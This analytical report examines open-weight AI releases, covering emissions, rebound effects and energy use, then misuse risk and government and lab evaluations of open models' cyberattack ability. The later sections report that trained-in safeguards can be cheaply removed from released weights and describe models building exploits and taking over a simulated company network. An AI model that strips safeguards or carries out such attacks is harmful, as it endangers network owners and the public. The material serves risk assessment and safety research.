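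Most of these tests emit little CO₂ compared with a large training run. Hugging Face evaluated more than 3,000 models for its Open LLM Leaderboard between June 2024 and January 2025, using GPUs that were idle between jobs. Its *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance* (2025) reports that evaluating some of the better small community models emitted less than 5 kg of CO₂ each. At 5 kg each, 3,000 evaluations would emit 15 tonnes, but the larger models emitted more, so the true total could be well above that.

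Hugging Face's leaderboard saved electricity whenever someone read a score instead of running the test. But hobbyists and small groups had made many of the 3,000 models by fine-tuning existing ones, and perhaps nobody would have tested these so thoroughly without a public ranking. The leaderboard may therefore have caused more testing than it avoided.

NAS-Bench-101 is a purer example of results replacing computation. It is a table of results from a large number of neural networks, trained in advance so that researchers working on software that designs such networks can look up how well a design performs instead of training it. Building the table took over 100 TPU-years (a TPU is Google's equivalent of a GPU), while a comparison without it would take from 1 to 100 GPU-hours or more. If a TPU-hour and a GPU-hour are roughly equal, the table must replace about 8,800 comparisons of 100 hours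 each, or 876,000 of one hour, to save as much computation as it took to build. That is a lot of use, but possible for a popular research tool.

Shortening tests is an alternative to sharing them. Researchers found that they could cut the compute needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order, because many questions in an ordinary benchmark provide much the same information about a model. For tests of agents, the best reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5, so published results are more useful there.

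*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt to collect such results in a public database. Developers, universities and leaderboards save their scores in 31 formats, and the project converts them into one. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The group behind it, the EvalEval coalition, has since added summaries called evaluation cards to help people interpret the scores. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the University of Edinburgh host the coalition (EvalEval, *Introducing Evaluation Cards*).

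Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all these tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even excluding the expensive tests for agents. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a cost of $500,000, for example, would correspond to 200,000 GPU-hours and emissions of about 90 tonnes. The actual saving could be larger or smaller, because a result may replace dozens of tests or none, depending on how popular it is.

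People will use a published score only if they trust it, and they often have reason not to. Two sources gave LLaMA 65B MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because they used different evaluation harnesses. In the database, 98% of the entries do not record which service or software ran the model, although that choice can affect the answers. A company choosing a model may also be wary of scores from the developer selling it.

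Repeating a test can also be worthwhile. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of HELM's benchmarks on three models and compared the answers one by one. For one benchmark, the software had changed and selected different examples, so the old and new scores could not be compared. On another, EleutherAI's Pythia model had a score of zero in the official records because its answers were blank. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves, it answered and got some questions right.

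## Extra models, extra use and the energy of running open models

Published weights, data and test results all make AI cheaper to build and use, and people usually do more of something when it gets cheaper. The rebound effect is the part of an expected saving that disappears for this reason:

Rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Suppose a release should save 100 tonnes of emissions by sparing someone a training run, but people respond to the free model with extra computing that emits 40 tonnes (the induced activity in the net-saving formula). The actual saving is 60 tonnes, so the rebound is 40%. A rebound of 100% cancels the saving, and anything higher means the release has raised emissions. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient engines led people to burn more coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*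 (2024) quotes him calling it "a confusion of ideas" to expect the economical use of fuel to reduce consumption.

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies the idea to AI. In a direct rebound, people use more of something because it became cheaper, as when a company halves the cost of its chatbot and lets customers ask twice as many questions. In an indirect rebound, the company spends the savings on something else, such as a second AI product.

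As evidence of direct rebound, they point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, although the chips keep getting more efficient. Similarly, Google reports cutting the energy for a typical Gemini text prompt by a factor of 33 in a single year, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), but its total emissions had risen by 48% between 2019 and 2023.

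Rising totals are weak evidence of rebound, though, because AI use would have grown anyway as models improved and more people heard of them. Only the growth caused by lower costs counts as rebound. Efficiency gains can also offset growing demand for years. Between 2012 and 2018, demand for computing grew exponentially, but data centres' electricity use rose by only about 5% because companies moved their work to large, efficient sites. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* cites this period but says the pattern no longer holds. It found exponential growth in the energy used for training, which it calls consistent with a "producer rebound", in which developers use efficiency gains to train larger models.

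### Whether derivatives outweigh their base model

Raza and colleagues argue that open models have a rebound problem. The company that runs a closed model can meter its electricity, but an open model branches into fine-tuned versions, merges and quantised copies made by thousands of people, most of whom don't report the electricity they use. Each derivative takes little compute, but Raza and colleagues hold that together they can use several times as much as training the base model did.

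Their example is Llama 3, whose versions with 8 and 70 billion weights took 7.7 million GPU-hours and emitted 2,290 tonnes. They take 146 derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each and conclude that these total 0.5 to 3 times the base's compute.

That does not follow from their numbers. If each of the 146 derivatives took the maximum of 500 GPU-hours, the total would be 73,000 GPU-hours, or just under 1% of the base. It would take 7,700 derivatives of that size to reach half the base and 46,200 to reach three times the base. The count of 146 is also doubtful, because it probably describes a different model. Raza and colleagues take it from Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, who drew a family tree with 146 derivatives for IBM's Granite 3.1.

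In the slides for a conference talk, Raza and colleagues replaced the 146 with more than 50,000 published derivatives of Llama 3, and lowered the bottom of their range from 0.5 to 0.3. This makes the claim much more plausible:

| Number of derivatives | Average GPU-hours each | Total GPU-hours | Share of base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 500 | 73,000 | 0.9% |
| 7,700 | 500 | 3.85 million | 50% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 200,000 | 2.6% |
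| 50,000 | 46 | 2.3 million | 30% |
| 50,000 | 462 | 23.1 million | 300% |

The 4 GPU-hours in the third row come from Raza and colleagues' example of a light fine-tuning run. To reach 30%, about 4,600 of the 50,000 derivatives would have to be full fine-tuning runs of 500 GPU-hours, if the rest used almost no compute. That is possible, but to reach 300%, nearly all the derivatives would have to be runs of that size, which is very unlikely when so many are quantised copies that take minutes or hours to make.

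Fine-tuning can take far more than 500 GPU-hours, however. Wang and colleagues put the emissions of the average popular fine-tuned model at 8 tonnes, which would be 27,000 GPU-hours at Llama 3's rate of about 0.3 kg per GPU-hour. It would take only 146 such models to emit half as much as the base model. A single derivative can outweigh its base model if a company trains it for long enough, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. If derivatives outweigh a base model, the cause is more likely to be a few companies with large budgets than many hobbyists.

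Fine-tuned models account for about 4,000 (7%) of the 60,000 tonnes that Wang and colleagues estimated for popular models on Hugging Face. That estimate leaves out almost all of the site's roughly two million models, because few reach 5,000 downloads. If fine-tuning each of those emitted only 0.70 kg, as in Raza and colleagues' example, they would add 1,400 tonnes. If one in twenty took 500 GPU-hours instead, they would add about 16,000 tonnes, and fine-tuning's share of the new total would rise to roughly a quarter. Failed attempts and private models would add more.

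Even an exact total of the emissions from a model's derivatives would overstate the emissions that its release caused, because people would have made some of those derivatives from another base model anyway. When several good base models are available, this is probably true of most derivatives.

### Reporting the compute behind derivatives

In March 2026 Raza and colleagues checked what the model cards of ten releases on Hugging Face disclosed:

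| Information | Base models (5) | Derivatives (5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 4 | 0 |
| Energy | 1 | 0 |
| Emissions | 4 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 |
| Which model it came from | 5 | 5 |

The sample behind this striking contrast is tiny and not very well chosen for the purpose. Judging by their names, at least three of the five derivatives are quantised copies, whose makers had little compute to report. The cards are therefore better evidence of the habits of people who repackage models than of those who train them further.

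Raza and colleagues propose a voluntary reporting standard called Data and Impact Accounting. A developer would list the chips, running time, water use, carbon intensity and base model, and say whether each figure was measured or estimated. Software such as CodeCarbon would record much of this automatically, and sites such as Hugging Face would add up the figures for each family of models. Raza and colleagues want major open releases to include these reports by 2027.

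They expect that reporting could cut redundant compute by 15–30%, because developers could check whether the derivative they need already exists, and by 30–50% once reporting became a norm. They offer no data for either range, only a comparison with conference checklists that led researchers to report more about their experiments. Developers can already search Hugging Face for a suitable derivative, and knowing its emissions would not make it easier to find.

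A better reason to adopt the standard is that it would replace guesses such as "1 to 500 GPU-hours" with figures from the people who did the training. It would help less with estimating the energy used to run models. Raza and colleagues suggest combining standard tests of energy per query with download counts, but download counts don't show how much a model is used. The same file may answer a million questions for one person and never be opened by another.

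### How demand responds to price

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency improves, and demand responds to price. Economists measure the response as a price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. (Published estimates carry a minus sign because price and use move in opposite directions.) Suppose that energy and price per token both fall to a fraction c of their old level, and call the elasticity ε. Then:

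New use = old use × c^(−ε)

New energy = old energy × c^(1 − ε)

At an elasticity of exactly 1, the extra use cancels the whole saving. Above 1, total energy rises and the Jevons paradox applies.

The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used its records to compare how much developers use the same open model when the companies hosting it charge different prices. Since the weights are identical, a difference in use cannot come from one model being better. They estimated a price elasticity of 1.11. A simpler calculation that did not control for differences between models gave 0.55.

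*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found a far weaker link between price and use. Across models, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. The next table shows what each estimate would mean if a model's price halved because it needed half the energy per token.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Change in use | Change in total energy | Rebound |
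|---|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | 0.06 | +4% | −48% | 4% |
| Demirer and colleagues, simple version | 0.55 | +46% | −27% | 46% |
| Demirer and colleagues, same model at different hosts | 1.11 | +116% | +8% | 116% |

None of these estimates is the elasticity of the whole market, which is what matters for emissions. The lowest is probably too low, because the best models are both expensive and popular, and this hides some of the response to price. The highest is too high, because it includes customers moving to a cheaper host, which raises that host's use but not the total. OpenRouter's software also sends some queries to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response is not a customer's decision.

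For these reasons Demirer and colleagues think the Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they leave the long run open, since a company may need a year or more to find new uses for a cheaper model. They also found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because customers switched to better models. If the better models also use more energy per token, the switch causes a rebound that doesn't show up in token counts.

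A natural experiment in the summer of 2026 seems at first to show a much stronger response. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenAI discounted two of its GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, on OpenRouter and left the third, Sol, at full price. Together with OpenAI's cuts to list prices, the discounts lowered the price of Terra by about 60% and Luna by about 90%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose to 5.6 times its earlier level for Terra and 13.8 times for Luna, against 1.1 times for Sol. These increases imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

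But OpenAI had launched all three models only on 9 July, so use was still growing for reasons other than price. When the discounts ended, the prices of both models doubled, but their combined daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discounts. Some customers may also have moved from OpenAI's own API to OpenRouter for the lower price, which would not increase total use.

It is harder to tell how much of the use was new. OpenRouter calculates that three-quarters of Terra and Luna's gain in share came from other companies' models. But models can lose share without being used less, and OpenRouter reports that use of models outside the OpenAI family rose slowly over the period. If that use would have risen faster without the discounts, OpenAI took business from its rivals. If not, most of the extra tokens were new use.

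### Price cuts that save no energy

The rebound formula assumes that a price falls because something became more efficient. An open release often lowers prices by letting many companies compete to run the same weights. The model still uses as much energy per token as before, so no energy saving offsets the extra use. At an elasticity of 0.55, halving the price through competition raises total energy use by 46%, whereas halving it through efficiency lowers total energy use by 27%.

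Competition from open models may also increase the use of closed ones. On 30 July, OpenAI cut its list prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that cheaper Chinese open-weight models had added to the pressure on the company. OpenAI itself emphasised efficiency. In a passage quoted by Willison, it says better software had lowered its serving costs by 20%. That could explain the cut for Terra but only a fraction of the cut for Luna. If releases by DeepSeek or Moonshot account for some of the rest, open release caused some of the electricity use of Luna's new users. Counts of open models' downloads or derivatives would not include that electricity.

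Some customers choose closed models even when open ones are cheaper. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Nagle and Yue (2025) likewise found that closed models handled 80% of tokens on average at six times the price. They estimate that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers.

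Whether a new model adds to total use or replaces an older model seems to depend on the kind of model. Demirer and colleagues tracked daily use around several launches in 2025. As use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet grew, use of its predecessor fell by nearly the same amount. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, appeared to add to total use. Both models are closed, but many open models compete on price as Gemini 2.0 Flash did, so their releases may also add to total use.

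### Energy per answer

Publishing a model's weights does not change the electricity it takes to run the model. Open and closed models differ in energy use when they differ in size, answer length, or where and how people run them.

The energy needed to run an open model depends heavily on its size. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) lists models whose GPUs used from 0.06 to 3,426 watt-hours for 1,000 queries. The lowest figure is for bert-tiny, which can sort short texts but not hold a conversation, and the highest is for Command R+, a large chat model. The weights of both models are public.

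This range suggests that open release can also reduce emissions by letting users switch to smaller models, apart from any training it avoids. A company that sorts customer complaints with a large hosted chatbot could instead fine-tune a small open model and use a tiny fraction of the energy per complaint. If the chatbot uses 1 watt-hour per query, replacing a billion queries would save about as much electricity as training DeepSeek-V3 used. Providers of closed models also offer small models, but open release gives users many more to choose from.

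Comparisons with closed models are difficult because few companies publish measurements. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models with no environmental disclosure. Many writers instead repeat the claim that a ChatGPT request takes 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this claim to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no part in running ChatGPT, combined with a 2009 figure for web searches. About half of the 100 news articles they examined repeated a version of it. Raza and colleagues cite more recent work by Google that puts a query below 1 watt-hour. Comparing an open model with the older ChatGPT figure therefore tends to make the open model look too good.

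The length of the answer also affects energy use, because a model does roughly the same work for every token it writes. Hugging Face compared 2,742 open models on the same hardware for *CO₂ Emissions and Models Performance*. Larger models generally emitted more CO₂, but some fine-tuned models were so wordy that they used far more energy than their size suggested. Among versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion weights, the official fine-tuned models used about twice as much energy as those from the community.

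If that held in ordinary use, letting outsiders modify a model would have reduced the energy needed to run it. But Hugging Face suspects that some community developers had tuned their models to the tests, in which case the answers would be short only on the tests. Smaller models showed no consistent pattern, and the community versions of Qwen2 and Mistral used more energy.

Hugging Face also found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, emitted more than expected because they ran very slowly. Many large open models, including DeepSeek-V3, have this design. But Hugging Face ran every model with its general-purpose Transformers library. Commercial hosts normally use faster, specialised software, so the result may not apply to them.

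Requests are also getting longer. *State of AI* found that the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 to over 6,000 tokens in under two years, mainly because programmers now submit large amounts of code, while the average answer grew from 150 to 400 tokens. Reading a token takes less computation than writing one, but prompts four times as long and answers nearly three times as long can still offset much of the efficiency gained per token.

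### Shared services, private servers and laptops

A GPU can answer several queries at once for only slightly more energy than a single one, so providers group queries from different users into batches. A popular service has enough traffic to fill its batches, while a private server in a hospital or law firm may handle one question at a time and sit idle until the next. Very large data centres also tend to lose the least energy to cooling and other overhead, as Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford note.

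Waiting takes electricity too. On the cluster that trained BLOOM, idle servers drew 37% as much power as busy ones. If a private server behaves the same way, its energy per answer depends heavily on how much of the time it is busy:

| Share of time busy | Energy per answer, compared with a server that is always busy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 4.3 times |
| 5% | 8 times |
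| 1% | 38 times |

These figures leave out the advantage of batching and the emissions from manufacturing, so the real gap could be wider. For the training runs in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, making the hardware typically accounts for about a quarter of the carbon footprint. A server that is idle nine-tenths of the time spreads its manufacturing emissions over far fewer answers. An organisation can reduce the waste by sharing a server between departments or switching it off at night.

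But users can send their queries to a company that hosts an open model instead of running it themselves. By late 2025, OpenRouter had 90 companies that host models, mostly open ones, and Demirer and colleagues found that in some cases more than 20 of them served the same model. A busy host can batch queries to an open model just as OpenAI does with its own. If twenty hosts each keep a copy ready for a few customers, they lose part of the benefit of batching, and each has to do its own engineering. The 20% saving that OpenAI reports came partly from rewriting software that had left GPUs idle, and a small host may not have the staff to do that.

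Laptops and phones avoid much of the idle cost, because people already own them and leave them on for other reasons. Suppose a laptop draws an extra 60 watts while it runs a small model and writes 20 tokens a second. An answer of 400 tokens then takes 20 seconds and uses about 0.33 watt-hours, which is in the same range as a query to a large service, though the laptop's model would be much less capable. Laptops and phones compare less well if people buy new ones to run AI. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford cite Apple Intelligence, which works only on recent iPhones, as an example of this indirect rebound.

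The electricity grid can affect emissions more than any of these factors. An answer that takes 2 watt-hours on an underused server in France, at 0.06 kg per kWh, emits 0.12 grams. One that takes 0.5 watt-hours at an efficient service on a grid at 0.4 kg per kWh emits 0.2 grams. Someone who runs an open model can choose a clean grid, or at least knows which one they are on, whereas customers of a closed service usually can't tell where their queries are processed. But most people who download a model probably run it wherever they are, so open release allows this saving without guaranteeing it.

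### Training compared with all data-centre electricity

Training DeepSeek-V3 took 1.07 GWh, enough energy for about 2.1 billion answers at an assumed 0.5 watt-hours each. ChatGPT alone receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to OpenAI figures that Raza and colleagues cite. If a release saves someone a training run of that size but leads to about 2.1 billion extra queries over its lifetime, those queries use as much energy as the release saved, a rebound of 100%.

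Data centres used about 415 TWh of electricity worldwide in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Raza and colleagues use a global average of 0.445 kg of emissions per kWh. At that rate, the electricity produced about 185 million tonnes of emissions. Wang and colleagues put the emissions from training every popular model on Hugging Face at 60,000 tonnes. That is 0.03% of the data-centre total, even though it covers several years of training and the data-centre total covers only one year.

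Two adjustments raise training's share of emissions. The first is to include experiments and failed runs, which the 60,000 tonnes mostly leave out. The whole Olmo 3 project emitted 6.6 times as much as its final runs. If that ratio applied to every model, the total would be about 390,000 tonnes, or 0.2% of data-centre emissions. The second is to compare training with AI servers alone, because data centres also do much besides AI. AI servers in the United States used 53–76 TWh in 2024, which at 0.4 kg per kWh is 21–30 million tonnes. The original 60,000 tonnes is 0.2–0.3% of that, and the larger total would be between 1% and 2%.

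These shares may have changed since then, because data centres are using more electricity and training has been growing quickly. The IEA expects data centres to use 945 TWh by 2030. On that path, they would use about 550 TWh in 2026 and emit about 245 million tonnes, if grids became no cleaner in the meantime.

Whether open release raises or lowers emissions therefore depends more on how it changes AI use than on the training it avoids. In 2024, the world's data centres emitted 60,000 tonnes about every three hours.

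## How open release makes harmful use easier

Some of the extra use that a free model brings is harmful. Anyone who downloads the model, whether a hospital or a fraudster, avoids the cost of pretraining and pays only the much smaller cost of adapting it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimate that training the Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million GPU-hours at $1.80 each. At the same price, a fine-tuning run of 500 GPU-hours costs $900. Very few criminals could afford the training, but many could afford the fine-tuning, and those who can use the model unmodified pay for neither.

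Open release benefits the climate when adopters would otherwise have trained a model themselves, but it raises the risk of misuse mostly through people who could not have trained one. Meta's remark that only a few players can develop large language models therefore weakens its environmental claim and strengthens the concern about misuse.

Malicious users have the same alternatives to a released model as anyone else, so the release increases the harm they can do only if the new model serves their purpose better than the best of those alternatives.

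### Control that the developer gives up

Kapoor and colleagues list five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can alter them more freely, and users can run them on their own hardware. The developer can't withdraw them, and it can't monitor or moderate their use. The first three are much of the appeal of open models, but the privacy a hospital gets from running a model on its own hardware is also available to a criminal who wants to hide their prompts.

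A developer that changes its mind about a release can delete its files from Hugging Face, but it can't delete the copies people have already made, which they can share through file-sharing networks. Limiting downloads to approved users is hard to enforce. Meta tried this with the first Llama models in 2023, and the weights soon spread well beyond the researchers it had approved.

The provider of a hosted model can refuse requests, close accounts and watch for signs of misuse. When someone finds a way around its safeguards, it can fix the weakness for every user at once. A developer that publishes weights doesn't see what people run on their own machines or on rented servers. It could arrange some monitoring with companies that host open models, since they know which models their customers use, but a malicious user can choose a host that doesn't take part. Anyone with the weights can also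 cheaply remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them.

Running a model with a trillion weights still requires several expensive GPUs and the knowledge to set it up. These barriers deter casual misusers more than organised groups, which can rent the hardware by the hour.

The loss of control matters most when the developer has misjudged the model. A company can't reverse the decision to publish a model, though it can still publish a closed one later. Outsiders may also make the model more dangerous after its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing a model with others on release day doesn't settle how much harm may follow, because later fine-tuning can weaken its protections. It recommends that developers test again after any material change in training or tools. Developers can retest after their own changes, but they will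 never hear of most changes that others make.

Hosted models can be misused too. Their filters sometimes fail, and the same request to look for flaws in a program can come from a criminal or from the engineer who maintains it. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that open models "potentially present a higher risk", but that developers of all powerful models should have them tested, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

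### Measuring the risk that a release adds

In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for caution. According to Kapoor and colleagues, Seger's group described how malicious users could employ open models to spread disinformation on social media, write scam emails tailored to a particular victim, and carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Kapoor and colleagues reply that all three dangers existed before open models did. To show that open release makes them worse, an analyst has to estimate the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what closed models and older tools already make possible. They divide the estimate into six steps and apply them to the use of AI to find security flaws in software. The last column gives their answers from February 2024.

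| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Finding security flaws with an open model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw to succeed |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Several layers of security, scanning by defenders, rewards for people who report flaws |
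| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add | No known case of malicious users succeeding this way |
| 5. Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to the added risk | Defenders can use the same models, and have better access to their own systems |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the conclusion | Defenders keep the better tools and invest in them, and stronger models don't upset the balance |

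They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images made without the subject's consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but once a user had tuned an open image model to depict a specific person, anyone could run it on a laptop without special skill. The developer of a closed image model could at least try to block such requests. The framework therefore doesn't favour release in every case, and its result for one kind of harm is a poor guide to its result for another.

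The low estimate for security flaws depends heavily on the sixth step, which is now its most outdated part. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest increases in cyber capability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An analyst repeating the estimate today could not assume that stronger models leave the balance between attack and defence roughly unchanged.

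Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven published studies of misuse and judged six of the studies incomplete. For example, they found that Seger and colleagues' work on cyberattacks gave no estimate of the existing risk and no evidence of what open models would add to it. They stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. It just doesn't establish whether open release increases the risk.

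Researchers have not filled the gap since. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says most evaluations don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

The framework's designers admit that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. The second limit is more serious for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't withdraw the weights when an unforeseen danger appears.

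### Small increments and a rising baseline

Critics of judging each release by its marginal risk object that small increases add up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each new open model makes some kind of attack 5% cheaper than the previous model did. No single release looks alarming, but after twenty releases the attack costs about 36% of its original price (0.95²⁰).

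The baseline for measuring added risk also rises with each release. Once one developer has published a capable model, the next can compare its own model with that one and report almost no added risk. If three companies publish equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own adds little to the other two, and nobody is responsible for the risk they created together.

The same problem came up with avoided training runs, which several base models can prevent together even if none of them does so alone. A developer should measure climate benefit and risk against the same baseline, whichever one it chooses. If it measures the benefit against a world with no open models and the risk against a world with many, the release will look better than it would if either baseline were used for both.

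Defenders of the marginal approach can answer that nobody deciding about a release today can undo earlier ones. If criminals already have an equally good model, withholding another protects no one and deprives legitimate users of it. This argument is strong for a single developer but weak for a government, because a government's rules cover the whole series of releases and can affect where the series stops.

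The *International AI Safety Report* considers marginal risk useful for keeping restrictions proportionate. It recommends that companies or regulators set a level of risk they will tolerate, then compare each release with both that level and the previous release. A fixed limit prevents risk from building up gradually over successive releases, but only if it stops the first model to exceed it. Otherwise, the next developer can again argue that the harm has already been done.

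The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. For someone whose account OpenAI would close, the best earlier open model may be a more relevant baseline. A new open model can be months behind the best closed models and still be far better than anything a criminal could previously run without supervision.

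### The gap in cyber capability

Most public evidence on how far open models trail closed ones in dangerous abilities is about cyberattacks. In July 2026, AISI used two kinds of test to compare two leading open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or breaking into a website. A technically minded beginner could do the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest usually require an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best models of February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

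The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. To take it over, a model has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model from the previous November. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. A model may also stall halfway because it can't carry out a long plan, rather than because it lacks a particular hacking skill.

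AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in the same month. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers. It used a statistical method to combine results from several cyber benchmarks, estimating a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. GLM-5.2 again matched Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. In overall ability, which also covers mathematics, science and programming, it matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

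In October, Epoch AI measured a newer open model, GLM-5.3, on an index of cyber capability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

| Tested by | Test | Open model | Closed models with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
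| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Combined cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at the time | 6–7 months |

The organisations used different tests, so the rise from four months to six or seven doesn't show that open models fell further behind. But Epoch AI did find a longer lag for cyber capability than for general ability, where the lag was four months.

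### What a lag in months leaves out

A four-month lag means that an open model has matched a closed model that is four months old. It doesn't show how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which may be far more capable. CAISI's tests included ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, or exploit, and earns points for partial progress. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points and Mythos Preview earned 57%, although Mythos Preview was two months older.

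Moonshot's Kimi K3 slightly narrowed the gap with the leading closed models in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in that round of testing. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

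Kimi K3 took over the whole of The Last Ones, a simulated network, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI infer that the model can attack a small, weakly defended company network without help once someone has given it a way in. A well-defended network would be harder to attack than The Last Ones, which has no staff fighting back, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route to full takeover.

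In July AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Adding four to seven months to Mythos Preview's April announcement gives a date between August and November, but at the time this was only a projection.

GLM-5.3 arrived within that window. Z.ai announced it in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested it for Anthropic and found that, like Mythos Preview, it was good at building complete exploits on its own (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Vonk's *Open weights, no brakes* (2026) cites Anthropic figures showing that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, which required taking control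 of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

Anthropic is not a neutral judge, because it competes with Z.ai and had restricted Mythos Preview on the grounds that such abilities were dangerous. But its figures make its rival's model look capable, and Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

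GLM-5.3 doesn't match the leading models at everything an attacker has to do. The security company Irregular ran it through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Epoch AI's result also puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six or seven months before its announcement, which predate Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is probably unusually strong at writing exploits and more ordinary at the rest of the work.

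Developers can also tune a model, on purpose or not, to do well on public tests. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The analysis covers general ability, and part of the difference may come from outside hosts running the open models badly. But CAISI found something similar with GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, while it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

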